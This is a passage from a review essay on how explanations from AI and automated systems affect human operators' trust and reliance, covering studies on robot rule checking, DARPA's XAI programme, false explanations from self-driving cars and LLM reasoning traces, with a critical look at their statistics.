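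For each case, Ventura and colleagues asked separately about trust, trustworthiness and estimated accuracy. The answers correlated at between 0.87 and 0.93, so participants may have been giving one general impression three times. They also never had to accept or reject a prediction, so the study did not measure reliance. A pooled correlation between explainability and trust, such as the one reported with the evidence on how failures lower trust, can be no more informative than the trust measures it is based on.

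The participants looked at still images. Such a study can show that people can understand an explanation, but not that a driver could read it while her car drifts out of its lane. Konaev and colleagues point out that most research on trust between people and machines takes place under closely controlled laboratory conditions. They also cite evidence that people with a high workload are more prone to automation bias, which includes following a machine's wrong advice. Laboratory studies with a low workload may therefore underestimate how often operators would accept a wrong answer at work.

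If the system is a neural network, researchers usually don't know why it produced a given output. They can record that an explanation raised trust, or even that people made better decisions with it, without knowing whether it described what the network did. Participants can give the same ratings whether the explanation was true or false but plausible.

### Checking a robot from its rules

Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, avoided this last problem by testing people on rules whose consequences were known exactly. The rules were written in signal temporal logic, a formal language for stating what must be true at which times, which engineers can use to limit what a robot may do. Because the rules determine which plans the robot may follow, a reader who gets them wrong has not been misled by an unfaithful explanation. Researchers often describe such rules as interpretable, but Siu and colleagues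 found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that made claims of this kind, none of which had tested them on people.

The experiment had 62 participants, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods. They saw the starting position of a capture-the-flag game on a grid, along with a set of rules for the blue team. They had to decide whether every plan the rules allowed would win, whether some allowed plan could lose, or whether no plan could satisfy the rules. Each participant answered 30 questions.

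On average they got 45% right. Half of the rule sets were valid, meaning every allowed plan would win, so answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50%.

Participants did lean towards judging the rules valid. They were right more often than wrong about valid rules, but wrong more often than right when the rules allowed a loss. Siu and colleagues suspect that many stopped looking once they had found one winning plan. Suppose the rules require a robot to fetch the flag by step 20 and to keep clear of an opponent until step 15. A robot that is home with the flag by step 15 wins, but the rules also let a slower robot walk into the opponent at step 16. An engineer who considers only the fast robot will approve rules that permit a collision.

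Participants saw the rules as formulas, indented English text or decision trees, and the format made no significant difference to their accuracy. They tended to prefer the text. Researchers who asked only which format was easiest would have recommended it, despite having no evidence that it helped people find errors. Participants who knew formal methods scored somewhat higher overall, but they were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

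Siu and colleagues decline to apply their figures directly to real robots. Participants were new to the task, a mistake cost them only a small payment, and they had no experience of how often such rules are valid. An engineer who checks rules for a living might do better. But the study's task may also have been easier than hers, since her rules would probably be longer and the opponents in the game never moved.

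In a follow-up from the same laboratory, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), in *STL*, tested whether practice with examples would help. Some participants had to draw paths for the robot before they answered. They needed three winning paths to call a set of rules valid, and one losing path that obeyed the rules to call it invalid. Those who also had software to check whether each path obeyed the rules averaged 67% correct, those who drew without it 66%, and a control group that drew nothing 62%. Guessing would give 50%, because there were only two possible answers this time.

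The differences between the groups were not statistically significant, but with only about 15 people per group and widely varying individual scores, the study could easily have missed a real improvement of five percentage points. The results do make a large improvement unlikely. The exercise may also have encouraged the habit it was meant to correct, because three winning paths don't rule out a losing one.

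The literature count and both experiments come from one laboratory and share some authors. Other groups would need to repeat the experiments with people who approve robots' rules as part of their job.

### DARPA's programme

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) tried to develop explanations for users on a much larger scale. It planned its explainable AI programme in 2015 and ran it from 2017 to 2021 to help end users understand, trust and manage AI systems (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, 2021, *DARPA’s Explainable AI (XAI) program*). Gunning and Aha, in *DARPA’s Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, describe the aim more carefully, as building systems that users can understand and "appropriately" trust. They divide the work into building models that are easier to explain, designing interfaces for the explanations, and finding out what makes an explanation psychologically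 effective.

The programme's intended users included operators who give an autonomous system a task and need to understand how it makes decisions so that they can use it properly on later missions. This fits the National Academies committee's view that explanations help mainly between uses of a system. But the programme's planned product was for developers. DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, the programme's web page, describes a portfolio of methods that would let developers choose how to balance performance and explainability.

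DARPA counted about 12,700 participants in the programme's user studies, roughly 1,900 of them supervised. The programme's leaders concluded that users prefer systems that explain their decisions over systems that only announce them, and that explanations improve performance only if the task is hard enough.

The first conclusion is about what people like, and the experiment with the robot's rules suggests that this is a poor predictor of what they can do. The second is more useful, but it doesn't specify what makes a task hard. An explanation could help an intelligence analyst whose task is hard because she has to sort ambiguous evidence, but a longer message makes the task harder for a pilot who has only eight seconds.

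One team in the programme built an AI helper for a small task in the strategy video game StarCraft II. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) describes how players did the task alone, with the helper before it was explained to them, and with the helper afterwards. The team made the task hard enough for the helper to be useful, and gave players a reason to learn when it worked well and when it didn't. Many of the players' ideas about how the helper worked were badly wrong, and the team had to correct them before the explanations could do much good. Players with more accurate ideas worked better with the helper.

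Playing with the helper is closer to an operator's job than rating pictures, because the players had to decide how to use the helper and experienced the results. But if everyone went through the stages in the order described, some of the later improvement could be due to practice. Good players may also have been quicker both to understand the helper and to win with it.

### What defence researchers still want to know

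The National Academies committee reported in 2022 that researchers still did not know which information about a system helps most, how to display it, or when. The studies it reviewed differed widely in what they showed people. The committee asked for research that compares types of information across tasks, users and levels of time pressure, and for design guidelines.

Experts disagree most clearly about when operators should get information. Some argue that operators of learning systems need more of it in real time, because their training will go out of date. Others reply that people in combat will be too busy to review a machine's performance, so they must get this information in training and briefings beforehand, or in reviews afterwards. Both could be right about different jobs, since only some operators have time to read while they work.

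The committee also asked when an explanation is worth the attention it takes, and how to keep explanations from making operators trust a system more than is warranted. It asked whether a system should adapt its explanations to each operator or let operators choose what to ask. In military work, part of the reason for a decision may be classified, so the system would have to withhold it from some operators. The committee said nobody knew how withholding it would affect them.

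US military research budgets included little work on these questions. Konaev and colleagues searched descriptions of US military research for the 2020 budget year and found the word "trust" in 18 of 789 research components on autonomy (2.3%) and 11 of 287 on AI (3.8%). This too is a keyword count, so it misses projects that study trust under another name. Konaev and colleagues say many other descriptions mentioned related features such as reliability, robustness or transparency.

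They conclude that defence research favours technical features over the study of trust, partly because trust is hard to measure. They give the example of a soldier who drives one of the trucks in a partly unmanned convoy and needs to know what the system will do if it meets an obstacle. Engineers can build a function that answers her question, but only by testing it with drivers can they learn whether she would understand the answer on a bad road and keep a safe distance because of it.

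### How far display research carries over

Human factors researchers have studied for decades how pilots and plant operators use displays and alarms. Much of that work never appears in a search for "explainable AI", so the field can look emptier than it is. The National Academies cite a review by Wickens and colleagues of 15 studies of automation transparency. The review found that showing people what a system was doing reduced the problems they have when they are no longer actively controlling it.

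A 2016 experiment by Mercado and colleagues, which the committee also cites, measured how often participants accepted a software agent's advice when it was right and rejected it when it was wrong, both of which calibrated trust requires. When the display showed the agent's reasoning as well as basic information, correct acceptance rose by 11% and correct rejection by 12%. When it also showed how uncertain the agent was, correct acceptance rose by another 2% and correct rejection by another 14%. If the added information had only made people more trusting, correct rejection would not have risen.

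These results don't yet support a general rule about communicating uncertainty. Konaev and colleagues describe a simulation with a robotic mule that accompanies soldiers. Adding information about uncertainty did not increase trust beyond the level already achieved by information about the robot's intentions, reasoning and expected results. The committee also found mixed effects on trust, and in some studies displays of uncertainty increased workload.

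Findings about human limits should carry over to systems that learn. A pilot can read the same number of words in five seconds whether a neural network or a fixed program produced them. The arithmetic of false alarms doesn't depend on how the detector works either. About ten of every eleven alarms from the fault detector in the earlier example were false, so crews learned to doubt it.

Suppose the detector then learns from new data, and its false alarms fall from one in a hundred healthy flights to one in a thousand. Crews now hear about two alarms in a thousand flights, one of them real. Their habit of doubting the alarm has become dangerous, but the alarm sounds the same and is so rare that a crew could take years to notice the change. Display research explains why the crew ignores the alarm, but the crew also needs to be told that the detector has changed.

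The National Academies list explaining changes in a system's behaviour as a separate research need. They note that developers can already update ordinary automation remotely with little notice to the operator, and that learning makes the problem worse. They want ways to tell people quickly what has changed, perhaps by comparison with what the operator already knew.

A model that stays fixed after training avoids this problem, and its operators can build up useful experience with it. Its limits may still be hard to display. A designer can add a warning light for a known condition, such as icing or a failed sensor, because she knows what should trigger it. But she may not know which conditions make a neural network fail, and the network may not detect when it is in one. The National Academies single out such systems as needing particular attention.

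*Design and Validation of Learning Aware HMI For Learning-Enabled Increasingly Autonomous Systems* (2025) presents a cockpit display for a system that adapts to its pilot. The display shows the pilot what the system has learned from her responses and preferences, and a bar turns from green to red when there is an alert. If she does not respond within five seconds to a warning about an unreliable sensor, the system automatically switches to a reliable one. The designers use formal verification, a mathematical proof that a design meets its specification. This can establish that the message appears on time, but tests with pilots are needed to find out whether five seconds is long enough to understand what the system has learned and object to it.

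## How explanation failures lower trust

Motley's Brookings article contains a common argument for giving operators explanations. An operator who does not understand why her machine teammate made a decision will probably trust it less. Operators who lack trust are likely to delay decisions and action, although armed forces want these machines partly because they speed decisions up. The argument has three premises:

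1. An operator who does not understand a system's decision trusts it less.
2. An operator who trusts a system less delays its actions or refuses them.
3. The system deserved her reliance, so the delay or refusal costs performance.

Motley qualifies her claims about trust and delay with words such as "probably" and "likely", and cites the leaders of DARPA's programme rather than an experiment. She assumes the system deserved to be relied on. Researchers have tested parts of all three premises, but seldom with working operators.

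### How closely explanation and trust are linked

For *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, Atf and Lewis (2025) searched three databases for computer science papers from 2017 to 2024 that mentioned both explainability and trust. The search returned 1,305 results, and they kept the 90 studies that reported usable statistics. Across these, the average correlation between a system's explainability and people's trust in it was 0.196, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.174 to 0.218. They call the link "moderate" in some places and "weak" in others, but it is weak on the scale they quote.

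A correlation of 0.196 accounts for about 4% of the variation in trust. If both measures follow a bell curve, about 56% of people who get an above-average explanation also have above-average trust, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated.

The narrow confidence interval describes the average over all the studies, which differed a great deal. Atf and Lewis attribute about 78% of the variation between results to real differences between studies rather than to chance. From the spread they report, a rough calculation puts the true correlation in a new study between about 0.01 and 0.37. Explainability might therefore barely matter to trust in one control room and matter noticeably in another, and the average doesn't predict how much it matters in a particular one.

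Of the 90 studies, 60 measured trust with questionnaires, and the rest used methods such as interviews and observation. A person who likes a system may rate both its explanations and its trustworthiness highly, which produces a correlation even if the explanations had no effect on trust. This is plausible because participants in the skin lesion study by Ventura and colleagues gave almost the same answers to questions about trust and accuracy.

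Trust can also come from information unrelated to how a system works. Atf and Lewis describe a project in Vienna in which residents helped create a tool that showed each person's carbon footprint. Detailed accounts of the calculation did little to build their trust. They trusted the tool largely because they believed it was made by researchers rather than by a company seeking profit. In Lee and See's terms, they relied on information about purpose rather than process.

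These results only weakly support the first premise. They also compare better and worse explanations in general, so they provide little evidence about what happens when a particular explanation is false.

### False explanations of good driving

Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2025), in *What Did My Car Say?*, tested false explanations while keeping the system's performance the same. They made 27 short videos of a simulated self-driving car in situations such as a pedestrian stepping into the road or another driver cutting in. They analyzed 24 of them, excluding three that turned out to contain imperfect driving, such as speeding.

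The 232 participants each watched nine scenarios three times. The car drove identically in all three versions of a scenario, but its explanation changed. A synthetic voice read out a dashboard message that gave the action ("what") and the reason ("why"). In one version both were correct, in another only the reason was wrong, and in the third both were wrong. After each video, participants rated the car and chose whether they would rather rely on it in that situation or take control themselves.

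| | Accurate | Wrong "why" | Wrong "what" and "why" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message as the car brakes for a pedestrian | "Braking, a pedestrian is crossing the road" | "Braking, a cyclist is crossing the road" | "Merging right, a cyclist is crossing the road" |
| Satisfaction with the explanation (0–10) | 6.38 | 3.13 | 2.20 |
| Confidence in the car's driving (0–10) | 5.16 | 3.68 | 2.84 |
| Comfort relying on the car (0–10) | 4.59 | 3.48 | 2.71 |
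| Would rely on the car | 37% | 24% | 16% |

Participants disliked wrong explanations. Their confidence in the driving also fell, which the researchers had not expected, since the driving was correct and identical each time. All the differences between the three versions were statistically significant.

A wrong reason alone produced nearly two thirds of the total fall in confidence. One participant said that a wrong description of the action hurt her confidence more than a wrong reason did, but the experiment didn't test this because no video paired a wrong action with a correct reason, a combination the researchers judged implausible.

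The content of the error also mattered. Some wrong descriptions were of actions that would have caused a crash if the car had taken them, while others were only of a wrong turn. Confidence in the driving was 0.45 points lower after the dangerous errors than after the harmless ones, and satisfaction was 0.46 points lower. Comfort may have been lower too, but that result was not quite significant.

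Participants also answered general questions about their trust in self-driving cars before and after the videos. Their trust did not fall detectably, although two thirds of the explanations they had just seen were false. They did feel they understood less about why such cars make decisions. The false explanations may have lowered trust only in the car and situation shown, or the four general questions may not have been sensitive enough to detect a change.

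The experiment is good evidence that false explanations can lower people's opinion of a system that works well, but weaker evidence about operators. The participants watched videos of 10 to 30 seconds online as would-be passengers, with nothing to steer and no risk of injury. Their mean age was 23.6, and many came from a pool of students who take part in studies for course credit. Because participants saw the same scene with three different messages, the errors were probably more obvious than they would be on the road, where a driver hears only one message and has other things to attend to.

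The experiment also had no version without explanations, so it cannot show whether a false explanation is worse than none. Kaufman and colleagues still advise companies to deploy explanations only if they are confident in their accuracy, and otherwise possibly not at all. This caution is sensible, but their data only support choosing accurate explanations over false ones.

Trust can fall in this way only if people notice the error. Anyone who can see the road can tell a cyclist from a pedestrian, but errors in identifying bird species are harder to spot. *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) studied that task with 136 participants, and some explanations were wrong even though the AI's advice was right. Both the faulty explanations and the participants' expertise affected how much they relied on the AI and how well they did with its help. A person who can't tell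 one warbler from another has no reason to lose trust when the explanation names the wrong wing marking, and an explanation can even make her more willing to accept a wrong answer.

### From distrust to refusal

Lee and See point out that trust does not completely determine reliance. In the driving experiment, for example, messages that would have meant a crash lowered confidence in the driving but did not detectably change how many people preferred to rely on the car. Kaufman and colleagues suspect that so few people were willing to rely on it after any error that the number could not fall much further.

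*A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001), a US Army Research Laboratory report, describes experiments in which most people chose their own answers over those of a more accurate machine. Students looked at about 200 slides of terrain, each for three quarters of a second, and judged whether a camouflaged soldier was present. After each judgment, they saw the answer given by a program called a contrast detector. At the end, they chose whether their own answers or the detector's would count toward a reward, a 50-cent cafeteria coupon for each correct answer in ten randomly chosen trials. Among students who had learned that the detector did far better than they had, 81% chose their own answers. In a similar study by Moes and colleagues, 67% of students ignored an aid that had made half as many errors as they had.

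Distrust explains only some of these refusals. In one of the experiments, nearly a quarter of the participants wrote that they trusted the detector less than themselves. Others gave reasons unrelated to the detector's quality, including one student who thought it fairer to be paid for her own performance. A clear explanation of how the detector worked would not have addressed that objection.

The order of events also mattered. In a related experiment, students saw the detector's verdict before they gave their own. They answered wrongly on 27% of the slides where the detector was wrong and on 13% of those where it was right, which the researchers interpret as more overreliance than underreliance. The two experiments aren't fully comparable, since one measured answers to single slides and the other measured a final choice about payment. But Motley's operators would usually see the machine's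 decision first, as the students in this related experiment did.

Dzindolet and colleagues propose that people compare their trust in the machine with their trust in themselves. Lee and Moray's findings fit this proposal. Their participants ran a simulated orange juice pasteurisation plant with three subsystems, each of which could run manually or automatically. Participants' use of automation depended on how they rated its ability against their own, and they seldom changed their choice during a session, even after a subsystem failed.

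The comparison may also explain why, at a given level of danger, people in the driving experiment were more willing to rely on the car in scenarios they considered harder to drive. Kaufman and colleagues suggest that people doubted they would do any better themselves.

If this account is right, an operator can lose trust in a system without using it differently. For example, a pilot might rate the autopilot 9 out of 10 for a task and herself 6. If a false explanation lowers her rating of the autopilot to 7, she still leaves it on. A colleague whose rating of the autopilot also falls from 9 to 7, but who rates himself 8, switches it off. Motley's second premise holds only for the colleague, even though both pilots lost the same amount of trust.

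There is less evidence about delay. Participants in the driving experiment gave their ratings after each video ended, so nobody measured how long they would have hesitated. The closest measure comes from *Impact of explanation on trust of a novel mobile robot*, in which supervisors had their own task to do while a robot worked autonomously. The researchers recorded how willing the supervisors were to focus on that task and leave the robot alone. Explaining what to expect from the robot helped counteract the effect of its novelty on this willingness. A supervisor who keeps checking a robot she doesn't understand loses time even if she never overrides it, and she loses more when she has a dozen robots to supervise.

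### When refusal costs performance

The coupon experiments meet the third premise, because the students knew that the machine was better and most of them still refused it. However, refusing it cost them little. A student who errs on 20% of slides when the detector errs on 10% would lose an average of 50 cents over ten trials by relying on herself. People may be more willing to refuse a machine out of pride in their own work when it costs them so little money.

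Higher stakes might make operators more or less likely to refuse to use automation. Dzindolet and colleagues predict that people work harder themselves when failure has serious consequences, and so use automation less, sometimes when they should use it. They suggest that disuse may be the bigger problem in combat, and mention interviews in which Gulf War soldiers said they had turned their automated systems off. They call for experiments that vary the consequences of failure, since the experiments they describe did not.

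Refusing to use a system hurts an operator's performance only when the system is better at the task than she is. For instance, an operator who refuses a recognition aid that fails in fog will get fewer answers right in clear weather and more right in fog. A questionnaire about trust could give the same result in both.

Motley's wrong-building case shows the benefit of delay. If the operator had distrusted the system enough to compare its target with her order, she would have caught the mistake before the strike. The check would have wasted time only if the designation had been correct. The case is therefore an exception to Motley's own argument, and it matters in practice because operators most need to slow down when a system fails without visible signs.

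### Explaining errors and surprises

Motley also suggests that an operator who does not understand why her machine teammate made an error may trust it less in future. Trust usually drops after an error anyway, so the question is whether an explanation reduces that drop.

*The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003) reports three studies that tested this, again with students looking for camouflaged soldiers. The students at first considered the automated aid trustworthy. After seeing it make mistakes, they distrusted even reliable aids, unless the researchers had told them why the aid might err. Students who knew the reason trusted and relied on the aid more, even when it did not deserve their trust.

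This supports Motley in the case of a reliable aid, because the explanation prevented an unjustified loss of trust. But the explanation had the same effect on trust in a poor aid, so it did not help the students tell good aids from bad ones, as calibrated trust requires. They may have assumed that an aid rarely fails if the cause of its failures is known. Knowing why an aid made past errors helps an operator only if she can then predict when it will make the next one, or if the engineers have removed the cause.

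People can also lose trust in a machine that has made no error. In an online study, Lyons, Hamdan and Vo (2023), *Explanations and trust*, showed 148 people videos of a search robot that first followed its planned path and later left it. After each search, the robot and its human partner held a debriefing. Participants trusted the robot less after it deviated and held it more responsible for what happened. The researchers compared four kinds of explanation in the debriefing. Trust fell least when the explanation gave the reason for the change of path and pointed out what the robot had detected in its surroundings.

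An apology would have been inappropriate here because a robot that leaves its path to avoid rubble has done nothing wrong. The explanation reduced the loss of trust but did not prevent it. It also came after the search was over, whereas the supervisor of a real search would have seen the robot leave its route and had to decide at once whether to call it back.

A true explanation can leave trust low when the operator objects to the machine's priorities. Kox, Hennekens and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice*, had participants follow a robot or virtual human partner through a simulated military mission. The partner was supposed to warn them of danger. After running into a hazard, some participants were told that the partner had failed to detect it, and others that it had put the mission first and taken the fastest route despite the risk.

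Both explanations restored participants' view of the partner's ability, but only the one about missing the hazard also restored their belief that the partner cared about their welfare and had acceptable principles. The results were the same whether the partner was a robot or a virtual human.

The participants had good reason to respond differently. A better sensor can prevent another missed detection, but a robot that takes the fast route because its designers prioritized the mission will do so again. A soldier who dislikes that priority should trust the robot less with her safety, no matter how clearly it explains its decision.

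Judging explanations by how much trust they restore also gives designers a reason to prefer false ones. If a robot took the risk deliberately, a false message that it had failed to detect the hazard would restore more trust than the truth, although Kox and colleagues did not test false messages.

### Whether lost trust returns

*When Robots Say No* (2025) reports mixed findings on which strategy best repairs trust in a machine and on whether trust returns to its earlier level. A more realistic goal than full recovery may be enough trust for the team to keep working, which could also keep people from trusting the machine too much.

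Muir, an early researcher on trust in automation, predicted that trust would fall quickly after a failure and recover slowly while the machine worked without errors. Dzindolet and colleagues point out that people's behaviour in the pasteurisation experiment did not match this prediction, because they rarely switched between manual and automatic control after a failure. Their trust may still have fallen and recovered, but a record of the switches alone would not have shown it.

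Evidence of good performance can reduce disuse without any explanation of how the machine works. Dzindolet and colleagues cite work by Bliss and co-authors in which people had learned to ignore alarms after false alerts, and publicising the alarm's trustworthiness reduced the problem. In Dzindolet and colleagues' own slide task, students rejected the contrast detector less often when they received feedback on its superior performance after every slide, at the end, or both. In the coupon experiment, though, most students refused the detector after hearing a summary of its results, so such feedback isn't always enough.

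These repair experiments all concern the machine's actions, such as missing a soldier or leaving its path. A false explanation creates a further problem, because the operator would normally use explanations to judge whether the machine has improved. If the car has just displayed "Merging right" while braking, a second message saying the fault is fixed will not reassure her much. A record that she or someone else has checked would be better evidence. The driving experiment could not show how trust recovers after such an error, because participants saw true and false messages in random order throughout.

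### When losing trust is rational

The participants in the driving experiment thought less of the driving even though it had not changed. Their reaction may have been reasonable, because a false explanation can be evidence of a fault that has not yet affected the driving.

Suppose 5% of cars have faulty perception. A faulty car gives a false explanation 40% of the time, and a sound one 2% of the time. Among 1,000 cars, 50 are faulty and 950 are sound. If each gives one explanation, about 20 of the faulty cars (40% of 50) and 19 of the sound ones (2% of 950) will give a false one. The probability that a car is faulty, given that its explanation was false, is therefore

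20 / (20 + 19) ≈ 51%.

One false message has raised the probability of a fault from 5% to 51%, even though the driving has not changed. A large loss of trust would be rational in this case.

A true message has a much smaller effect. About 30 faulty cars and 931 sound ones would give a true message, so hearing one lowers the probability of a fault only from 5% to about 3%. This is why trust can reasonably fall faster than it rises. After one false message, each true message multiplies the odds of a fault by 0.60/0.98, or about 0.61. After six in a row, the probability is still slightly above the original 5%, and after seven it is about 3.3%.

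An operator who regained her trust after about seven correct messages would therefore have good evidence for doing so, provided she had checked each one. The calculation also assumes that the errors are independent. If the perception system fails only in fog, seven correct messages in sunshine provide almost no evidence about the fault.

Good driving may be weaker evidence of sound perception than it seems. Suppose a car with faulty perception mishandles one scene in 100 and a sound car mishandles none. If a car has a 5% chance of being faulty, watching it handle nine scenes correctly lowers that chance only to about 4.6%. Under these assumptions, it would be reasonable for a viewer to give one false explanation more weight than nine correctly handled scenes. The driving experiment cannot show whether participants overreacted to false explanations, because they were not told how often sound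 and faulty cars give them.

A driver can be right to lose trust in a car and still be safer leaving it in control. If there is a 51% probability that the car has a fault that affects one scene in 100, the chance that it mishandles the next scene is about 0.5%. A driver who would mishandle 1% of such scenes herself does better to leave the car in control and have it inspected later. If the fault affects one scene in ten, the chance rises to about 5%, and she should take the wheel. Kaufman and colleagues warn that, in cars that sometimes need a human driver, people might respond to an explanation error by taking control at the wrong moment and causing an accident, though they did not test this.

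The 51% figure also depends on the explanations and the driving using the same perception, so that a fault in one shows up in the other. If a separate module generates the messages from camera images, its errors may be unrelated to control. Suppose this module gives a false explanation 10% of the time in both sound and faulty cars. Among 1,000 cars, 100 would then give a false explanation, and five of those would be faulty. The probability of a fault stays at 5%, so the false explanation gives the driver no reason to trust the car's driving less.

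Many designs will fall between these two cases. A dirty lens can cause errors in both the controls and a separate explanation module, while a badly chosen word affects only the message. A passenger who sees a pedestrian but gets the message "Braking, a cyclist is crossing the road" cannot tell which kind of problem caused the error.

Kaufman and colleagues suggest that designers could show separate indicators for the explanation system and the driving system, so that people do not blame one for the other's errors. They add that separate indicators could mislead people if the two systems are connected. Designers would first have to establish to what extent the systems share sensors and software, and then tell the operator. If the systems are separate, the operator should also know that a long run of correct explanations is not evidence that the car drives safely.

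## How explanations create trust that is not deserved

People who don't notice that an explanation is false may trust the system more than if it had given none, because they take its ability to give reasons as a sign of competence. Even a true explanation can have this effect. In a study by Dzindolet and colleagues, students trusted a poor aid more after learning why it might err. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) cites several studies in which the mere presence of an explanation increased people's trust in an AI's advice, and one in which trust rose regardless of the explanation's quality.

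Among people, an explanation is fairly good evidence of competence, because a colleague who can explain each step of a calculation has usually done the calculation. But the presence of an explanation is evidence of a system's competence only if competent systems give explanations more often than incompetent ones. A language model can produce a justification for a wrong answer as easily as for a right one, so an operator learns nothing from the presence of a justification and has to judge its content.

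### Early evidence

Several early experiments appeared to show that explanations improve people's decisions. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that the AI in these experiments was more accurate than the people it advised, often by a wide margin. In one experiment, people trying to spot deceptive reviews were right 51.1% of the time on their own and 74.6% with the AI's help, while the AI alone was right 87.0% of the time. Anything that made people agree with the AI more often, including blind trust, would have raised their score.

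Bansal and colleagues therefore matched the AI's accuracy to people's. They recruited 1,626 people online to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or to answer logic questions from the US law school admission test. Some participants saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, which highlighted the most influential words in a review or gave a short written argument for the answer to a logic question.

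Explanations did not significantly improve overall accuracy in any of the tasks. On the beer reviews, people were right 89% of the time when they saw only the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% when they also saw an explanation. Explanations tended to improve people's answers when the AI was right. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, they made answers worse when the AI was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

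Because no automated method produced reasonable explanations for the logic questions, the researchers wrote them. They based the explanations for right answers on a test preparation book and made up an argument for each wrong option in the same tone, so a well-written argument did not indicate a right answer.

### Exam problems that people could not solve

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested the kinds of explanation that language models commonly give. The participants were high school graduates who knew enough science to follow a solution but probably not enough to find one. Each participant saw an AI's answers to eight hard problems from the entrance exam for India's elite engineering colleges. Four of the answers were right and four were wrong. Participants earned 25 cents for each answer they correctly judged to be right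 or wrong.

The researchers randomly divided participants into five groups of 25. One group saw only the answers. The second also saw the reasoning trace, the text a language model writes before its answer, and the third saw a summary of that trace. The fourth saw a one-sided justification from a different model, which the researchers had told to explain why the answer was correct, even when it was wrong. The fifth saw arguments for and against the answer.

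| Explanation shown | All answers accepted | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Share of accepted answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.3% | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% |
| Reasoning trace | 64.5% | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 58.5% | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% |
| One-sided justification | 66.0% | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 57.3% | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% |

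People accepted more answers overall when they saw either a trace or a justification. With a trace, they accepted far more of the right answers and almost the same share of the wrong ones. This does not fit the claim in the paper's abstract that traces and justifications persuade people to accept answers regardless of whether they are correct. If the trace had only persuaded people, they would have accepted more wrong answers too.

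The paper's introduction also reports that traces and justifications significantly increased "false trust", the share of accepted answers that were wrong. But in the paper's results, this share was highest when people saw no explanation.

False trust is the share of accepted answers that are wrong, so it can fall even when people accept just as many wrong answers. Suppose people judge 100 right and 100 wrong answers. Without an explanation, they accept about 60 of the right answers and 54 of the wrong ones, so false trust is 47% (54 of 114). With a trace, they accept 75 right and 54 wrong answers, and false trust falls to 42%. An operator whose job is to stop bad actions needs to know what share of the wrong answers people accept. That share was highest with the one-sided justification and lowest with arguments for and against, and the trace did not change it.

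People accepted more right answers and rejected more wrong ones when they saw either summaries or arguments for and against than when they saw no explanation, although Palod and colleagues describe arguments for and against as the only format with this effect. The gap between the shares of right and wrong answers people accepted, which shows how well they told them apart, was about 21 percentage points with either arguments for and against or the trace, compared with 6 points with no explanation.

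The sample is too small to rank the formats. Each percentage for right or wrong answers rests on about 100 judgments by 25 people, and the paper gives no margins of error. Treating every judgment as independent gives a rough margin of error of about 14 points for the difference between 54.2% and 46.9%. The effect of arguments for and against on the acceptance of wrong answers could therefore be anywhere from a 21-point decrease to a 7-point increase. The increase from 54.2% to 58.0% with the one-sided justification is also well within the margin.

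The clearest difference is that people accepted right answers more often when they were shown a trace, by 14.6 points with a margin of error of about 13. Even this could be due to chance, because the table allows many comparisons and each person made several of the judgments. People in every group accepted roughly half of the wrong answers, but the study doesn't establish that explanations made this worse.

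After each judgment, participants said whether the explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They said yes for 83.0% of the one-sided justifications and 56.5% of the traces. But a different model wrote the justifications, so they could not describe how the AI reached its answers. Researchers also dispute whether traces are faithful, but the answering model did write them while working out its answer.

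When participants found a trace helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers but judged only 55.8% correctly, little better than chance. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted 35.6% and judged 66.7% correctly. A helpful trace may have convinced people that the answer was right. But they rated the trace after judging the answer, so some may have called it helpful because they already believed the answer.

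Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) found in *When AI Persuades* that people reported nearly the same trust in explanations written to mislead them as in honest ones.

### Showing arguments for and against together

Arguments for and against lowered the acceptance of wrong answers by 11 points and of right answers by 6, compared with the one-sided justification. If these differences are real, part of the effect is general caution.

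An example from the paper shows why arguments against an AI's answer may do little more than raise doubt. The AI had correctly solved an integral. The arguments against its answer were mostly lists of mistakes that somebody could make, such as getting a sign wrong, and did not identify one in the solution. Nearly the same list would apply to a wrong solution, so a reader who cannot do the integral is left with a doubt she cannot resolve.

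Bansal and colleagues had tried a similar format on the reviews, highlighting words that supported each of the two possible verdicts. People who saw these highlights were not significantly more accurate than people who saw only the words supporting the AI's verdict. The researchers then showed the opposing evidence only when the AI's confidence was low. People agreed with the AI less often in those cases, as intended, but their accuracy still did not rise significantly. The researchers suggest that people who begin to doubt the AI must still find the right answer themselves, and the display may not help them do that.

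*Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites earlier studies in which counter-explanations, which say why the AI might be wrong, reduced overreliance compared with supporting explanations. This helps overall only if people don't also reject too many correct answers. The paper therefore proposes showing counter-explanations only when a person's trust is high, to avoid making sceptical people more sceptical.

### Text, charts and source documents

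Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, tested whether the format of an explanation matters when its content stays the same. They analysed data from 283 people who predicted which university students would drop out. Participants made a first choice, saw the suggestion of an AI that was right in 73% of cases, and made a final choice. One group saw only the suggestion. The other groups also saw which of the student's data had influenced it, shown as a bar chart, a text or highlighting in the data table.

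Among people with no experience of AI, a text explanation raised the odds of switching to the AI's answer 6.5-fold when the AI disagreed with their first choice. The bar chart raised the odds 4.9-fold, while highlighting had no clear effect. Spillner and colleagues describe these people as 6.5 and 4.9 times as likely to switch, but those figures compare odds, not probabilities. A 6.5-fold increase in the odds would raise a 36% chance of switching to about 79%, a little more than double.

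The text persuaded these people almost as often when the AI was wrong as when it was right. They switched from a correct first choice to the AI's wrong suggestion in 73.3% of the cases where this could happen, and from a wrong first choice to its correct suggestion in 76.7%.

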